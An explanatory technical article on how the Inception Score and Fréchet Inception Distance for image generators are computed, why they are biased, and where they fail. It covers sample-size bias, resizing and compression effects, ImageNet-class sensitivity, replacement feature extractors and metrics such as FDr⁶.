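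The mismatch is worse for images with no matching ImageNet class. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) rules out the score for GANs trained on MNIST digits. A GAN trained on faces should produce only faces, so variety across ImageNet classes is not desirable. *Benchmarking Vanilla GAN, DCGAN, and WGAN Architectures for MRI Reconstruction* (2026) still reports the score for reconstructed medical scans, as an exploratory addition to standard measures of image reconstruction. ImageNet has no classes for what these scans show, so it is unclear what a higher score means.

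### Classifier weights, splits and sample size

Two classifiers can be almost equally accurate and still give different scores to the same images. Barratt and Sharma scored 50,000 real CIFAR-10 training images with three pretrained networks:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | Score of real CIFAR-10 images |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, PyTorch version | 77.2% | 9.74 |
| Inception-v3, Keras version | 77.7% | 10.85 |
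| Inception-v2, TensorFlow version | 75.6% | 11.24 |

A generator with a score of 10 would score higher than real images with the PyTorch version but well below them with the TensorFlow version. Barratt and Sharma argue that such differences are large enough to account for published improvements in the state of the art. They also found that the most commonly used code used a version of the network with 1,008 output classes instead of 1,000.

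Some recent work replaces the classifier. *iADD* (2026) computes an "Inception Score" with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. It converts the numbers CLIP outputs for an image into probabilities, although these numbers do not represent classes. The resulting scores are not comparable with ordinary Inception Scores.

The score also depends on the number of splits. With the PyTorch network, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images scored 9.91 as a single group, 9.87 in ten splits and 9.09 in 200 splits of 250 images. Smaller groups score lower because they contain too few images to cover the full range of classes, which makes the average prediction less varied than it would be over the full set. With one image per split, the average equals that image's prediction, so the score is always 1.

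Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, prove that this finite-sample bias is always downward and that its size depends on the generator. Using the same number of images for two generators therefore does not make the comparison fair, since the bias may lower one score more than the other. The bias shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ images. Chong and Forsyth compute the score at several values of $N$, fit a straight line against $1/N$, and estimate the score for infinitely many images from the line's value at $1/N = 0$.

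Splitting may also explain why Barratt and Sharma report a score of 63 to 66 for ImageNet validation photographs, far below the roughly 233 in the BigGAN experiments. Their entropy figure of 1.97 bits implies a score of about $1000/2^{1.97} \approx 255$ if the predictions cover the classes evenly. But if they made the ten splits with the photographs in class order, each split would contain only about 100 classes, and the scores would be much lower.

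### Deliberate inflation

Salimans and colleagues warned that optimising the score directly would produce adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier give a chosen answer. Barratt and Sharma tried this by repeatedly changing each pixel of an image by a tiny amount, in the direction that raised the classifier's probability for one of its 1,000 classes. They chose the next class for the next image, and so on through all 1,000.

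Starting from random pixels, this procedure reached a score of 986.10 out of 1,000, but the images still looked like noise. Starting from the output of a Wasserstein GAN trained on CIFAR-10, it reached about 900, and the images looked no more natural than before. The best scores in the literature at the time were around 10. Barratt and Sharma argue that using the score to choose hyperparameters or decide when to stop training pushes models in the same direction, though more slowly.

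### The score in 2026

Current generators outscore real photographs without any such trick. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng et al., 2026) used the same code to evaluate real ImageNet validation images and a wide range of recent generators, none of them GANs. The real images scored 232.2, while the generators in the main comparison scored between 256.7 and 318.8. Yet people preferred real photographs to the output of the strongest generators.

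The highest score in the paper came from a generator that Yang and colleagues had trained further to match the statistics of real images in the features of SigLIP, a network trained on images and text. Its score rose from 254.6 to 399.4, while its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71. The images did improve, as the average distance across six feature extractors fell from 13.70 to 5.85 and objects had better structure. But a score 72% above the score of real photographs cannot show how close the generator is to them. Generated images probably score so high because they tend to be clear, typical examples of their class, while many real photographs are cluttered or ambiguous.

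The score still detects outright failure. Yang and colleagues took a generator that normally works in 50 steps and had it produce images in one step, without retraining. Its score fell from 288.5 to 2.0.

Most researchers who report the score do so for continuity with earlier work. *TinyGAN* (2020) acknowledges the score's limitations but keeps it because earlier papers used it, and Yang and colleagues include it to compare their results with prior work. Adding it also takes almost no extra computation. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) calculates it from the Inception outputs already computed for FID, so it requires no new images.

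The Inception Score also suits a narrower use, as one indicator of images that do not clearly belong to any class. Such images lower the classifier's confidence. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025), which aims to reduce them, uses the score this way, alongside separate measures of fidelity and diversity.

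## How the Fréchet Inception Distance is computed, and its estimation errors

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones, using features from Inception-v3. Lower is better, and 0 means that the two sets' features have the same mean and covariance. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced FID in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* because the Inception Score does not compare generated images with real ones. Their paper mainly proposed separate learning rates for the generator and the discriminator, and they used FID to check whether this helped.

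### The computation

1. Resize every image in both sets to 299 by 299 pixels, the size that Inception-v3 takes.
2. Run each image through the network and record the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer, just before the layer that assigns classes.
3. For the reference set, compute the mean of each feature, which gives a list $\mu_r$ of 2,048 numbers. Also compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma_r$, a table of 2,048 rows and columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature, and its other entries record how each pair of features varies together.
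4. Do the same for the generated images to get $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$.
5. Put the four quantities into the formula:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the two means. In the second term, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the square root of a matrix is the matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself. If the two covariance matrices are equal, the second term is 0.

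Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with all the training images. They kept only the mean and covariance of the Inception features, because fully describing a distribution would take infinitely many statistics. They then treated the features as Gaussian, because a Gaussian is the least specific distribution with a given mean and covariance. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians. This distance is similar to the earth mover's distance, but it weights each movement by the square of the distance moved. Real Inception features are not Gaussian. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) note in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that the features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero.

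The formula also works with other feature extractors. Borji lists versions for video, music and molecules.

### One feature, two faults

With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just a variance, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real images.

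| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Spread term | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every image shifted by the same amount | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total collapse to one image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the real spread | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Smaller shift, partial collapse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |

The four faulty generators all score 1, although the shifted one keeps its full variety and the collapsed one has none. Reporting the two terms separately would distinguish a shift from a collapse, but not a collapse from too much variety. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that swapping the real and generated sets leaves the score unchanged, so it cannot show which set is more spread out.

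With several features, the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrices also affect the FID. Suppose that two features each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both sets, but have a correlation of 0.8 in the real images and none in the generated ones. A generator might, for example, draw cat ears and whiskers as often as they appear in the photographs, but without their tendency to appear on the same animals. The FID is then about 0.42, even though each feature's mean and variance match.

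### The disturbance experiments

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging real images on purpose. They computed the reference statistics from the whole of CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, and then altered 50,000 randomly chosen images in six ways, each at three increasing strengths:

- They blended in random noise, up to 75% of the image.
- They blurred the image with a Gaussian filter.
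- They placed five black rectangles at random positions.
- They twisted part of the image into a swirl.
- They turned 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels black or white.
- They replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the faces with ImageNet photographs.

FID rose with every increase in strength for all six kinds of damage, while the Inception Score fluctuated, stayed flat or moved in the wrong direction. But when Bińkowski and colleagues repeated the tests with a slightly different split of the data, the Inception Score followed the damage more consistently than Heusel and colleagues had reported. The tests therefore support FID more strongly than they count against the Inception Score. The damage was also severe, so the tests provide little evidence about whether a half-point difference in FID between two good generators is meaningful.

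### Why the score is too high with few images

The true mean and covariance of a generator's features are unknown, so the calculation uses estimates from a limited number of images. Errors in those estimates push the score up. Even if the generator is perfect, the average of a feature over 1,000 generated images will differ slightly from its average over 1,000 real ones. The formula squares this difference, so it adds to the score whether it is positive or negative. Because the score cannot be negative, these errors cannot cancel out across samples, and a perfect generator's average score stays above 0.

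Bińkowski and colleagues derived the exact expected FID for one Gaussian feature. By their formula, if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, a perfect generator has an expected FID of about 0.03 when 100 generated images are compared with 100 real ones. That is small, but Inception has 2,048 features, so each covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate.

Chen measured the effect by comparing real CIFAR-10 images with other real ones, for which the true distance is 0. The estimated distance was 24.3 with 2,000 images on each side and 1.99 with 25,000, so a generator that scores 24 on 2,000 images could be perfect. The same comparison on ImageNet, with only 512 images on each side, gave 58.6. An estimate from 512 images has no variation in at least 1,537 of the feature space's 2,048 directions.

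Each of the two CIFAR-10 scores multiplied by its number of images, $N$, is roughly 49,000, so the bias is proportional to $1/N$, as it is for the Inception Score.

In one of Bińkowski and colleagues' comparisons, a GAN trained on MNIST scored 3.4, better than the baseline of 4.3 for real test digits. They used features from a small digit classifier instead of Inception-v3. They drew 100,000 samples from the GAN, but the test set has only 10,000 digits, so the score for the real digits probably had the larger bias.

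### Why the error differs between models

Chong and Forsyth showed that the bias in FID differs between generators, so it can change their rankings. The same is true of the Inception Score. The FID bias is approximately $K/N$, where $N$ is the number of generated samples and $K$ depends on how much the generator's features vary and how sharply the FID formula curves near their mean and covariance.

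The one-feature case shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the real feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the reference set is unlimited. Generator A is perfect and generator B has a standard deviation of 0.9, so their true FIDs are 0 and 0.01. With ten images from each, Bińkowski and colleagues' formula gives an expected score of 0.155 for A and 0.140 for B. B scores better because its narrower output makes its estimates less noisy.

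They also built an example with 2,048 features and a non-Gaussian distribution similar to that of Inception features. The true distances of two artificial models were 1,123.0 and 1,114.8, so the second was better. With 50,000 samples, the estimates averaged 1,133.7 and 1,136.2, and they ranked the models incorrectly in all 100 trials. With 100,000 samples, they ranked the models correctly every time. The estimates varied by less than a point between trials, so repeating the measurement would have made the wrong ranking look reliable.

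Chong and Forsyth trained two convolutional GANs of identical design on CelebA and found that which one had the better FID depended on the number of images used to compute it. They concluded that nobody should compare generators by FID at any fixed number of images.

*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the error of ordinary FID for seven ImageNet generators, including GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models. With 50,000 images, the error averaged 0.629, with a standard deviation of 0.027 across the seven models. With 10,000 images, the average was 3.588 and the standard deviation 0.134. The bias was large but almost the same for every model, so at 50,000 images it could reverse only very close results. It matters more when the sample is small or when one model's images are much less varied than the other's.

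### Correcting the bias

Chong and Forsyth's correction, called FID∞, uses the same straight-line extrapolation to $1/N = 0$ as their correction for the Inception Score. They compute the features of 50,000 generated images once, choose 15 sample sizes spaced evenly between 5,000 and 50,000, and calculate the FID of a random sample of each size from these features.

For example, a straight line through Chen's two CIFAR-10 baselines, 24.3 at $1/N = 1/2{,}000$ and 1.99 at $1/N = 1/25{,}000$, reaches about 0.05 at $1/N = 0$, close to the true value of 0.

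Chong and Forsyth tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, and the predictions were accurate for all the GANs they tried. Spacing the sizes evenly in $1/N$ worked less well because it put most of the points at small sample sizes, where the scores are noisy. They also recommend drawing the generator's noise vectors from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws. For StyleGAN, a GAN that makes faces, Sobol sampling cut the standard deviation of the 50,000-image FID from 0.041 to 0.035.

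The result is only approximately unbiased, since the straight line omits smaller terms in $1/N^2$ and higher powers. Bińkowski and colleagues had already proved that no estimator of FID can be exactly unbiased for all distributions. Their proof mixes two distributions in proportions $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$. The expected value of any estimator based on $n$ samples is then a polynomial in $\alpha$, but the true FID contains the mixture's standard deviation, a square root that is not a polynomial.

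Chen, Li and colleagues worked out how quickly the errors shrink when the features are Gaussian and the reference statistics are known exactly. With $d$ features and $n$ images, the bias can reach about $d^2/n$ for ordinary FID and about $d^3/n^2$ for FID∞. Both also have a random error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which no method can avoid. For a fixed accuracy, the number of images must therefore grow with $d^2$ for ordinary FID, with $d^{3/2}$ for FID∞, and only with $d$ for the best possible method.

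They proposed two new estimators. The first, VALE, replaces the straight line with a curve that includes higher powers of $1/N$, and gives more weight to scores from larger samples, which are less noisy. The second, RTD, removes the cause of the bias more directly. Ordinary FID squares the error in the estimated covariance, and squared errors don't average to zero. RTD uses some of the images to get a rough covariance, writes the distance as a series of corrections to it, and estimates each correction by multiplying results from separate groups of images. Errors from separate groups are independent, so their products average to zero. RTD reaches the theoretical optimum.

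The test of the estimators on the seven ImageNet generators used an RTD estimate from 300,000 images as the true value. The table gives the average error with Inception features.

| Generated images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE (second order) | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.6 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

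Using RTD to set the true value could favour RTD, but at 50,000 images RTD also had the smallest error when Chen and colleagues set the true value with ordinary FID or FID∞. RTD fails badly at 10,000 images, and its guarantee requires far more images than features. They recommend RTD at 50,000 images and second-order VALE at 10,000, where VALE is about as accurate as FID∞ is at 50,000. Each estimate took at most two seconds on average, so almost all of the evaluation time is spent generating images.

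### Resizing and compression

Resizing, the first step, can change the score more than a better generator does. When a photograph is shrunk from 1,024 to 299 pixels a side, each new pixel replaces a block of more than three by three old ones, and a correct method averages over the whole block. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the common PyTorch and TensorFlow programs for FID averaged over a small neighbourhood of fixed size, however much the image shrank. The programs therefore skipped pixels, which made details such as hair and glasses noisy and jagged, an effect called aliasing.

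Parmar and colleagues measured the consequences on FFHQ, a set of high-resolution face photographs, and on faces from StyleGAN2, a later version of StyleGAN. The first column of scores compares real photographs with themselves, so every score in it should be zero. For the first two columns, they always resized the reference photographs with the bicubic method of Pillow, a Python image library.

| Resizing method | Real photographs against themselves | StyleGAN2, method applied to generated images only | StyleGAN2, method applied to both sets |
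|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

Only the two Pillow methods adjust the averaging to the amount of shrinking. The mismatch in the middle column can easily arise in practice, when one group publishes reference statistics and another compares its own images with them using a different program. The same generator then scores 7.45 instead of 2.98.

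Using the same resizing method for both sets of images removes most of the difference, but the methods that skip pixels still give lower scores. On MetFaces, a set of faces from artworks, the score was 65.32 with Pillow's bicubic method and 57.46 with PyTorch. Parmar and colleagues think that correct resizing preserves more detail, which makes the metric more sensitive to differences. When they trained a network to turn horses into zebras, the checkpoint with the best score could depend on which kind of resizing they used.

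File compression can also raise the FID. "On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" reports an FID of about 21 between FFHQ photographs saved as JPEG files at quality 75, Pillow's default, and lossless copies of the same photographs, all at 256 pixels a side. People can hardly tell the two sets apart. StyleGAN2 scores around 3 on these faces, and recent methods typically differ by less than 1.

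Compression can also improve a score. The LSUN church photographs are JPEG files saved at quality 75. A StyleGAN2 trained on them scored 4.00 when Parmar and colleagues stored its output without loss, and compressing the output at quality 87 improved the score to 3.48. The generator had learned only some of the artifacts that JPEG leaves in an image, and compression added more of them. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changed the score by less than 0.01.

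### The reference set

Errors in the reference statistics add to the bias in the same way as errors in the generated ones. In the one-feature example with 100 images on each side, about half of the 0.03 bias comes from the reference set. Extrapolating over the number of generated images does not remove this half, because the reference statistics stay the same. Heusel and colleagues used the full training set as the reference, while Bińkowski and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 models with the 10,000 test images. Even real images score well above 0 against such a small reference set, and Bińkowski and colleagues report a baseline of 6.1 for them.

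How the reference images are prepared also affects FID. To save computation, researchers often train on lower-resolution copies of a dataset and use those copies as the reference images. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ from 1,024 to 256 pixels in four ways and trained the same StyleGAN2 design on each version. The version that kept the nearest pixel gave an FID of 4.82, and the correctly averaged one gave 6.21. The more damaged photographs gave the lower score, probably because they contain less information and are easier to imitate.

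### What must match before comparing two scores

Two FID values are comparable only if the following were the same for both:

- the reference images, including their number, resolution and preparation
- the number of generated images, or the method of extrapolation
- the feature extractor, down to the version of its weights
- the resizing method, for the real and the generated images
- the file format and compression level of the saved images
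- any truncation or other setting that trades variety for quality

Even then, small gaps in FID can be due to chance. In Chong and Forsyth's tests, drawing another 50,000 images from the same GAN changed the FID with a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.06. Retraining the GAN changes the FID more. Parmar and colleagues found spreads of 0.09 to 0.23 across three training runs, so a lead of 0.2 between two models each trained once is weak evidence that the leading model is better.

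When a paper does not state these settings, it is safest to generate images from both models and score them with the same program. Parmar and colleagues released one, clean-fid, which resizes images correctly and includes reference statistics for common datasets. Scoring the same number of held-out real images with that program gives a baseline, roughly the score a perfect generator would get.

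## What the Fréchet Inception Distance misses

Two generators can have the same FID and produce very different images, even when both scores are computed from many samples with identical settings. One reason is that the formula uses only the mean and covariance of the features. The other is that the features come from Inception-v3, which was trained to classify ImageNet images, so they can leave out anything that does not help with that task. Replacing Inception-v3 can address only the second problem.

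### Different distributions at distance zero

Many distributions have the same mean and standard deviation. Suppose one feature follows a bell curve in the real images, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In generator A's images, the feature is always −1 or 1, equally often. In generator B's images, it is −0.5 four times out of five and 2 the rest of the time. Both generators match the real mean and standard deviation exactly, so both have an FID of 0, although each produces only two values of a feature that varies continuously in the real images.

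Chen proves that for every distribution whose features vary at all, there is a different distribution at a Fréchet Inception Distance of 0 from it. If the real features are not Gaussian, the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance is one example. If they are Gaussian, replacing the bell curve along each independent direction with two equally likely values, one standard deviation above the mean and one below it, gives a different distribution at distance 0.

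Using more images does not help FID distinguish distributions with the same mean and covariance, because it compares only those two statistics. Chen drew samples from a distribution with two clusters whose mean and covariance matched those of real CIFAR-10 features. The two-cluster features had an FID of 24.5 with 2,000 samples per set and 2.00 with 25,000, almost the same as the baselines for real images (24.3 and 1.99).

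Those samples were lists of features, which might not correspond to any image, so Chen repeated the test with pixels. The experiment started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. With Inception-v3 frozen, gradient descent changed the pixels until the mean and covariance of the images' features were close to those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. On CIFAR-10, the noise images scored 31.1 and the real ones 76.0.

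The small sample raises both scores, and the 58.6 is entirely finite-sample bias. Chen also fitted the noise images to the same reference set used to score them, including its sampling errors, an advantage the held-out photographs did not have. The experiment therefore proves that a low FID does not guarantee recognisable images, but not that noise would score better than photographs in an ordinary evaluation with 50,000 images.

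A GAN is unlikely to match the mean and covariance while getting everything else wrong, because its discriminator trains on images, not on these statistics. Less extreme versions of the problem are more plausible, and Chen tested several. In each test, Chen took 200 real CIFAR-10 images, reduced their features to 128 numbers, and damaged the features mildly and then severely. The table shows how often FID gave the severe version the worse score, which guessing would do half the time.

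| Damage to the features | FID ranked the severe version as worse |
|---|---|
| Shifting all of them in one direction | 98% |
| Changing the linear correlations between them | 100% |
| Moving some outside the region that real features occupy | 100% |
| Adding nonlinear dependence, with mean and covariance restored | 45% |
| Making them lopsided, with mean and covariance restored | 50% |
| Changing how often extreme values occur, with mean and covariance restored | 52% |
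| Splitting them into clusters, with mean and covariance restored | 55% |
| Shrinking them towards their average, as in mode collapse | 27% |

FID performed at about chance level wherever the test restored the mean and covariance. The 27% result has a different cause, because shrinking the features does change their covariance. With only 200 images, FID's smaller bias on the narrower features probably outweighed the true increase in distance.

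### Sensitivity to ImageNet classes

FID's features come from just before the layer that assigns ImageNet classes, so they are closely tied to those classes. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues tested how this affects FID on images of other things.

"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" examined which parts of an image affect FID most. It computed the statistics of 49,999 StyleGAN2 images, added one more, and measured how strongly FID would respond to a change in each region of the added image. For a StyleGAN2 trained on the FFHQ face photographs, the most influential regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception-v3 classifies a portrait by whatever else is in it, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard, and FID responded most strongly to the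 area around that object. On generated cats, for which ImageNet has several classes, the influential regions were mostly on the cat.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then asked how far FID would fall if the generated images matched the real ones in their predicted classes but were otherwise no better. They kept StyleGAN2 fixed and selected among its outputs so that each class was the most likely prediction as often as in the real data. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. A more thorough selection went further:

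1. Generate 250,000 candidate images, five times as many as the evaluation needs.
2. Give each image a weight, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID of the weighted set.
3. Draw 50,000 images at random, using the weights as probabilities and allowing repeats.

The table compares the results with the same distance computed on features from CLIP, which learned from captions rather than ImageNet classes. The dog dataset is smaller, so its test used 25,000 candidates.

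| Dataset | FID, ordinary sample | FID, selected sample | CLIP distance, ordinary sample | CLIP distance, selected sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

FID fell by 42% to 72%, normally a major advance, but the CLIP distance fell by only 4% to 11%. The selected images did not look clearly better. Images with the highest and lowest weights included realistic and visibly flawed pictures in about equal proportions.

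Some GANs have discriminators that use features from a network pretrained on ImageNet. This speeds up training and lowers FID, but the lower FID may overstate how good the images are. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared one such GAN, Projected FastGAN, with StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, using models that had about the same FID and covered a similar share of the variety in the real data. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and its Fréchet distance computed with CLIP features was much higher.

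They believe that the pretrained discriminator passes information about ImageNet classes to the generator, which then reproduces the mix of bow ties and seat belts more closely. The comparison does not prove this mechanism, because the two GANs also differ in design, but it does show that equal FIDs can hide an obvious difference in quality. When only one GAN in a comparison has an ImageNet-pretrained discriminator, a lower FID for that GAN needs to be confirmed with a feature extractor trained without ImageNet labels.

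### Differences that are not faults

FID can also rise because of a real difference between the two sets of images that has little to do with quality. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the score into parts to find such cases. FID is the average squared distance that features must move to turn one Gaussian into the other, so the average squared movement along one direction in feature space is that direction's share of the score. The shares along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the FID.

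They applied this to the text-to-image diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5, with everyday photographs from the COCO dataset as the reference. The FID was 14.6, and a single direction accounted for 24% of it. Lee and Kim used CLIP to match directions with descriptions and found that this one mostly reflected how simple the composition was. The generated images tended to show one clear subject, while COCO photographs are more cluttered. Another direction, which accounted for 2.5% of the score, corresponded to ImageNet food classes such as Dungeness crab, mashed potato and burrito.

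This explains why Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID against COCO gets worse when it takes more steps to produce each image, even though its scores on ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, improve. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from the simplicity direction. The same difference dominates when the features come from DINOv2, a newer network, so Inception-v3 is not the cause. The images do become less like COCO, but it is a mistake to interpret that as a loss of quality.

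### Replacing Inception-v3

FID's formula works with any feature extractor. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tried nine extractors on images from 41 generators trained on four datasets. They also mapped the image regions that most influence the distance with each extractor. The table gives their findings for six of the extractors.

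| Extractor | What it learned from | Most influential parts of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet class labels | The object that matches the predicted class |
| ConvNeXt | A larger set of ImageNet labels | Similar to Inception-v3 |
| SwAV | Images without labels | Often similar to the two classifiers |
| CLIP | Images with captions | A few main objects, such as the eyes and lips, or a bed |
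| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | Textures and shapes across the whole image |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | The overall structure as well as the main objects |

ConvNeXt is newer than Inception-v3 and was trained on more images and classes, so the narrow focus seems to come from training on class labels rather than from Inception-v3's age.

With Inception-v3 as the extractor, GANs tended to get better scores than diffusion models whose images human judges found more realistic, but this discrepancy largely disappeared with DINOv2. Greater variety in the GANs' output does not explain their advantage. GigaGAN, for example, matched the variety within each class of real ImageNet photographs less closely than most of the diffusion models did, yet it had a better FID.

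Stein and colleagues found that, for a given extractor, the Fréchet distance, its bias-corrected version and a kernel distance ranked the models almost identically. This suggests that, for published generators, the extractor matters more than the formula. Stein and colleagues consider the Fréchet distance sound when used with a good extractor, and they recommend the large version of DINOv2. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had listed SwAV as a viable alternative, but Stein and colleagues found it a poor one.

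DINOv2 has drawbacks too. Stein and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human judgements of realism, which do not measure variety, and the resulting distance favours realism over variety. One diffusion model still scored very well with it at a setting that greatly reduced variety within each class. A new extractor also does not solve the matched-moment problem. Chen drew artificial features from a Gaussian fitted to real CIFAR-10 features from DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. These artificial features scored 33.9, better than the 76.5 scored by held-out real images. CMMD, a kernel distance on CLIP features, changes both the extractor and the formula.

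### Training a generator to minimise FID

Researchers normally measure FID after training, but Yang and colleagues made it the training objective. FID is differentiable, so in principle a generator can follow its gradient. However, a reliable FID needs tens of thousands of images, far more than a training step can handle. When the team computed FID from a single batch of 1,024 images, training made the generator worse, raising its FID from 3.31 to 3.84.

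Their solution was to use different numbers of images for the statistics and for the gradient:

1. Before training, compute the mean and covariance of the real images' features once.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the existing generator and store the averages from which their mean and covariance follow.
3. At each training step, generate 1,024 new images and mix their statistics into the stored ones, with a weight of 0.1%.
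4. Compute the FID from the mixed statistics, but pass the gradient only through the 1,024 new images.

With this method, the same generator's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81, while 50,000 real validation photographs score 1.68 against the training set. The generator can score lower than real photographs because it learned to match the training set's statistics directly, whereas the validation photographs are an independent sample that differs randomly from the training set. Its lower score cannot mean that its images are more realistic than photographs.

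The images improved, but they were not the best that the method produced. Like the SigLIP-trained generator described earlier, copies that Yang and colleagues trained on DINOv2 or MAE features made images with better object structure. Their FIDs (4.89 and 6.42) were worse than the original generator's, so choosing among these models by FID would have meant choosing the wrong one.

In a deliberately excessive run, Yang and colleagues trained the generator to improve both FID and the Inception Score at 100 times the usual learning rate. The generator reached an FID of 2.09 and an Inception Score of 660, both much better than at the start, but its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours.

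### A ratio averaged over six extractors

These results led Yang and colleagues to propose FDr⁶, which combines six extractors. Raw Fréchet distances from different extractors are on different scales. The validation photographs score 1.68 with Inception-v3, 14.19 with DINOv2 and 0.04 with MAE. For each extractor $\phi$, Yang and colleagues therefore divide the distance of the generated images by the distance of the validation photographs, both measured from the training set:

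$$\mathrm{FDr}_\phi = \frac{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{generated},\ \text{training})}{\mathrm{FD}_\phi(\text{validation},\ \text{training})}$$

FDr⁶ is the average of this ratio over Inception-v3, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP and CLIP. Real validation photographs score 1, and a generator with a score of 2 is on average twice as far from the training set as they are. The table shows the ratios for the last experiment's generator, before and after training on different features.

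| Features used in training | FID | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt | DINOv2 | MAE | SigLIP | CLIP | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 1.98 | 1.93 | 10.13 | 13.81 | 31.03 | 23.30 | 13.70 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 1.26 | 7.52 | 8.51 | 26.02 | 21.07 | 10.81 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 2.91 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 10.88 | 16.92 | 15.83 | 8.47 |
| SigLIP | 7.71 | 4.60 | 2.69 | 4.27 | 9.09 | 3.61 | 10.84 | 5.85 |
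| SigLIP, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 4.65 | 2.36 | 6.94 | 9.81 | 4.20 |

After training on Inception-v3 features, the generator's images are closer to the training set than real photographs are when measured with Inception-v3, but 21 times as far away as real photographs when measured with CLIP. The extractors also have unequal influence on the FDr⁶ average. SigLIP and CLIP contribute about two thirds of the original generator's 13.70, while Inception-v3 contributes only 2%. A change in FDr⁶ may therefore come mostly from one or two extractors, so the separate ratios are worth reporting as well.

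Yang and colleagues note that FDr⁶ depends on which extractors go into the average. It still uses only means and covariances, so it shares the matched-moment problem. They also suspect that generated images have some flaws that none of the six extractors captures. They present FDr⁶ as a more robust automatic metric than FID alone, not as a substitute for human evaluation.

Other researchers have begun to use FDr⁶. *FeaTok* (Zhang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) makes it the main measure of image quality because FID can misrank modern generators, and moves FID to an appendix. The choice affects how FeaTok compares with a rival model, BAR-L. At the settings that use guidance, which trades variety for fidelity, BAR-L has the better Inception-v3 ratio (0.61 against 1.09 for the largest FeaTok model based on DINOv3), but FeaTok has the better FDr⁶ (3.08 against 4.11).

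FeaTok learns from features of DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, so its advantage could partly have the same cause that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected for Projected FastGAN. But its ratio is also better with CLIP (4.65 against 7.06) and MAE (3.73 against 5.02), which suggests the improvement is not limited to related extractors.

### Fréchet hacking

In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) demonstrate what they call "Fréchet hacking", in which training keeps lowering the Fréchet distance it targets while the images, or the distances computed with other feature extractors, stop improving or get worse.

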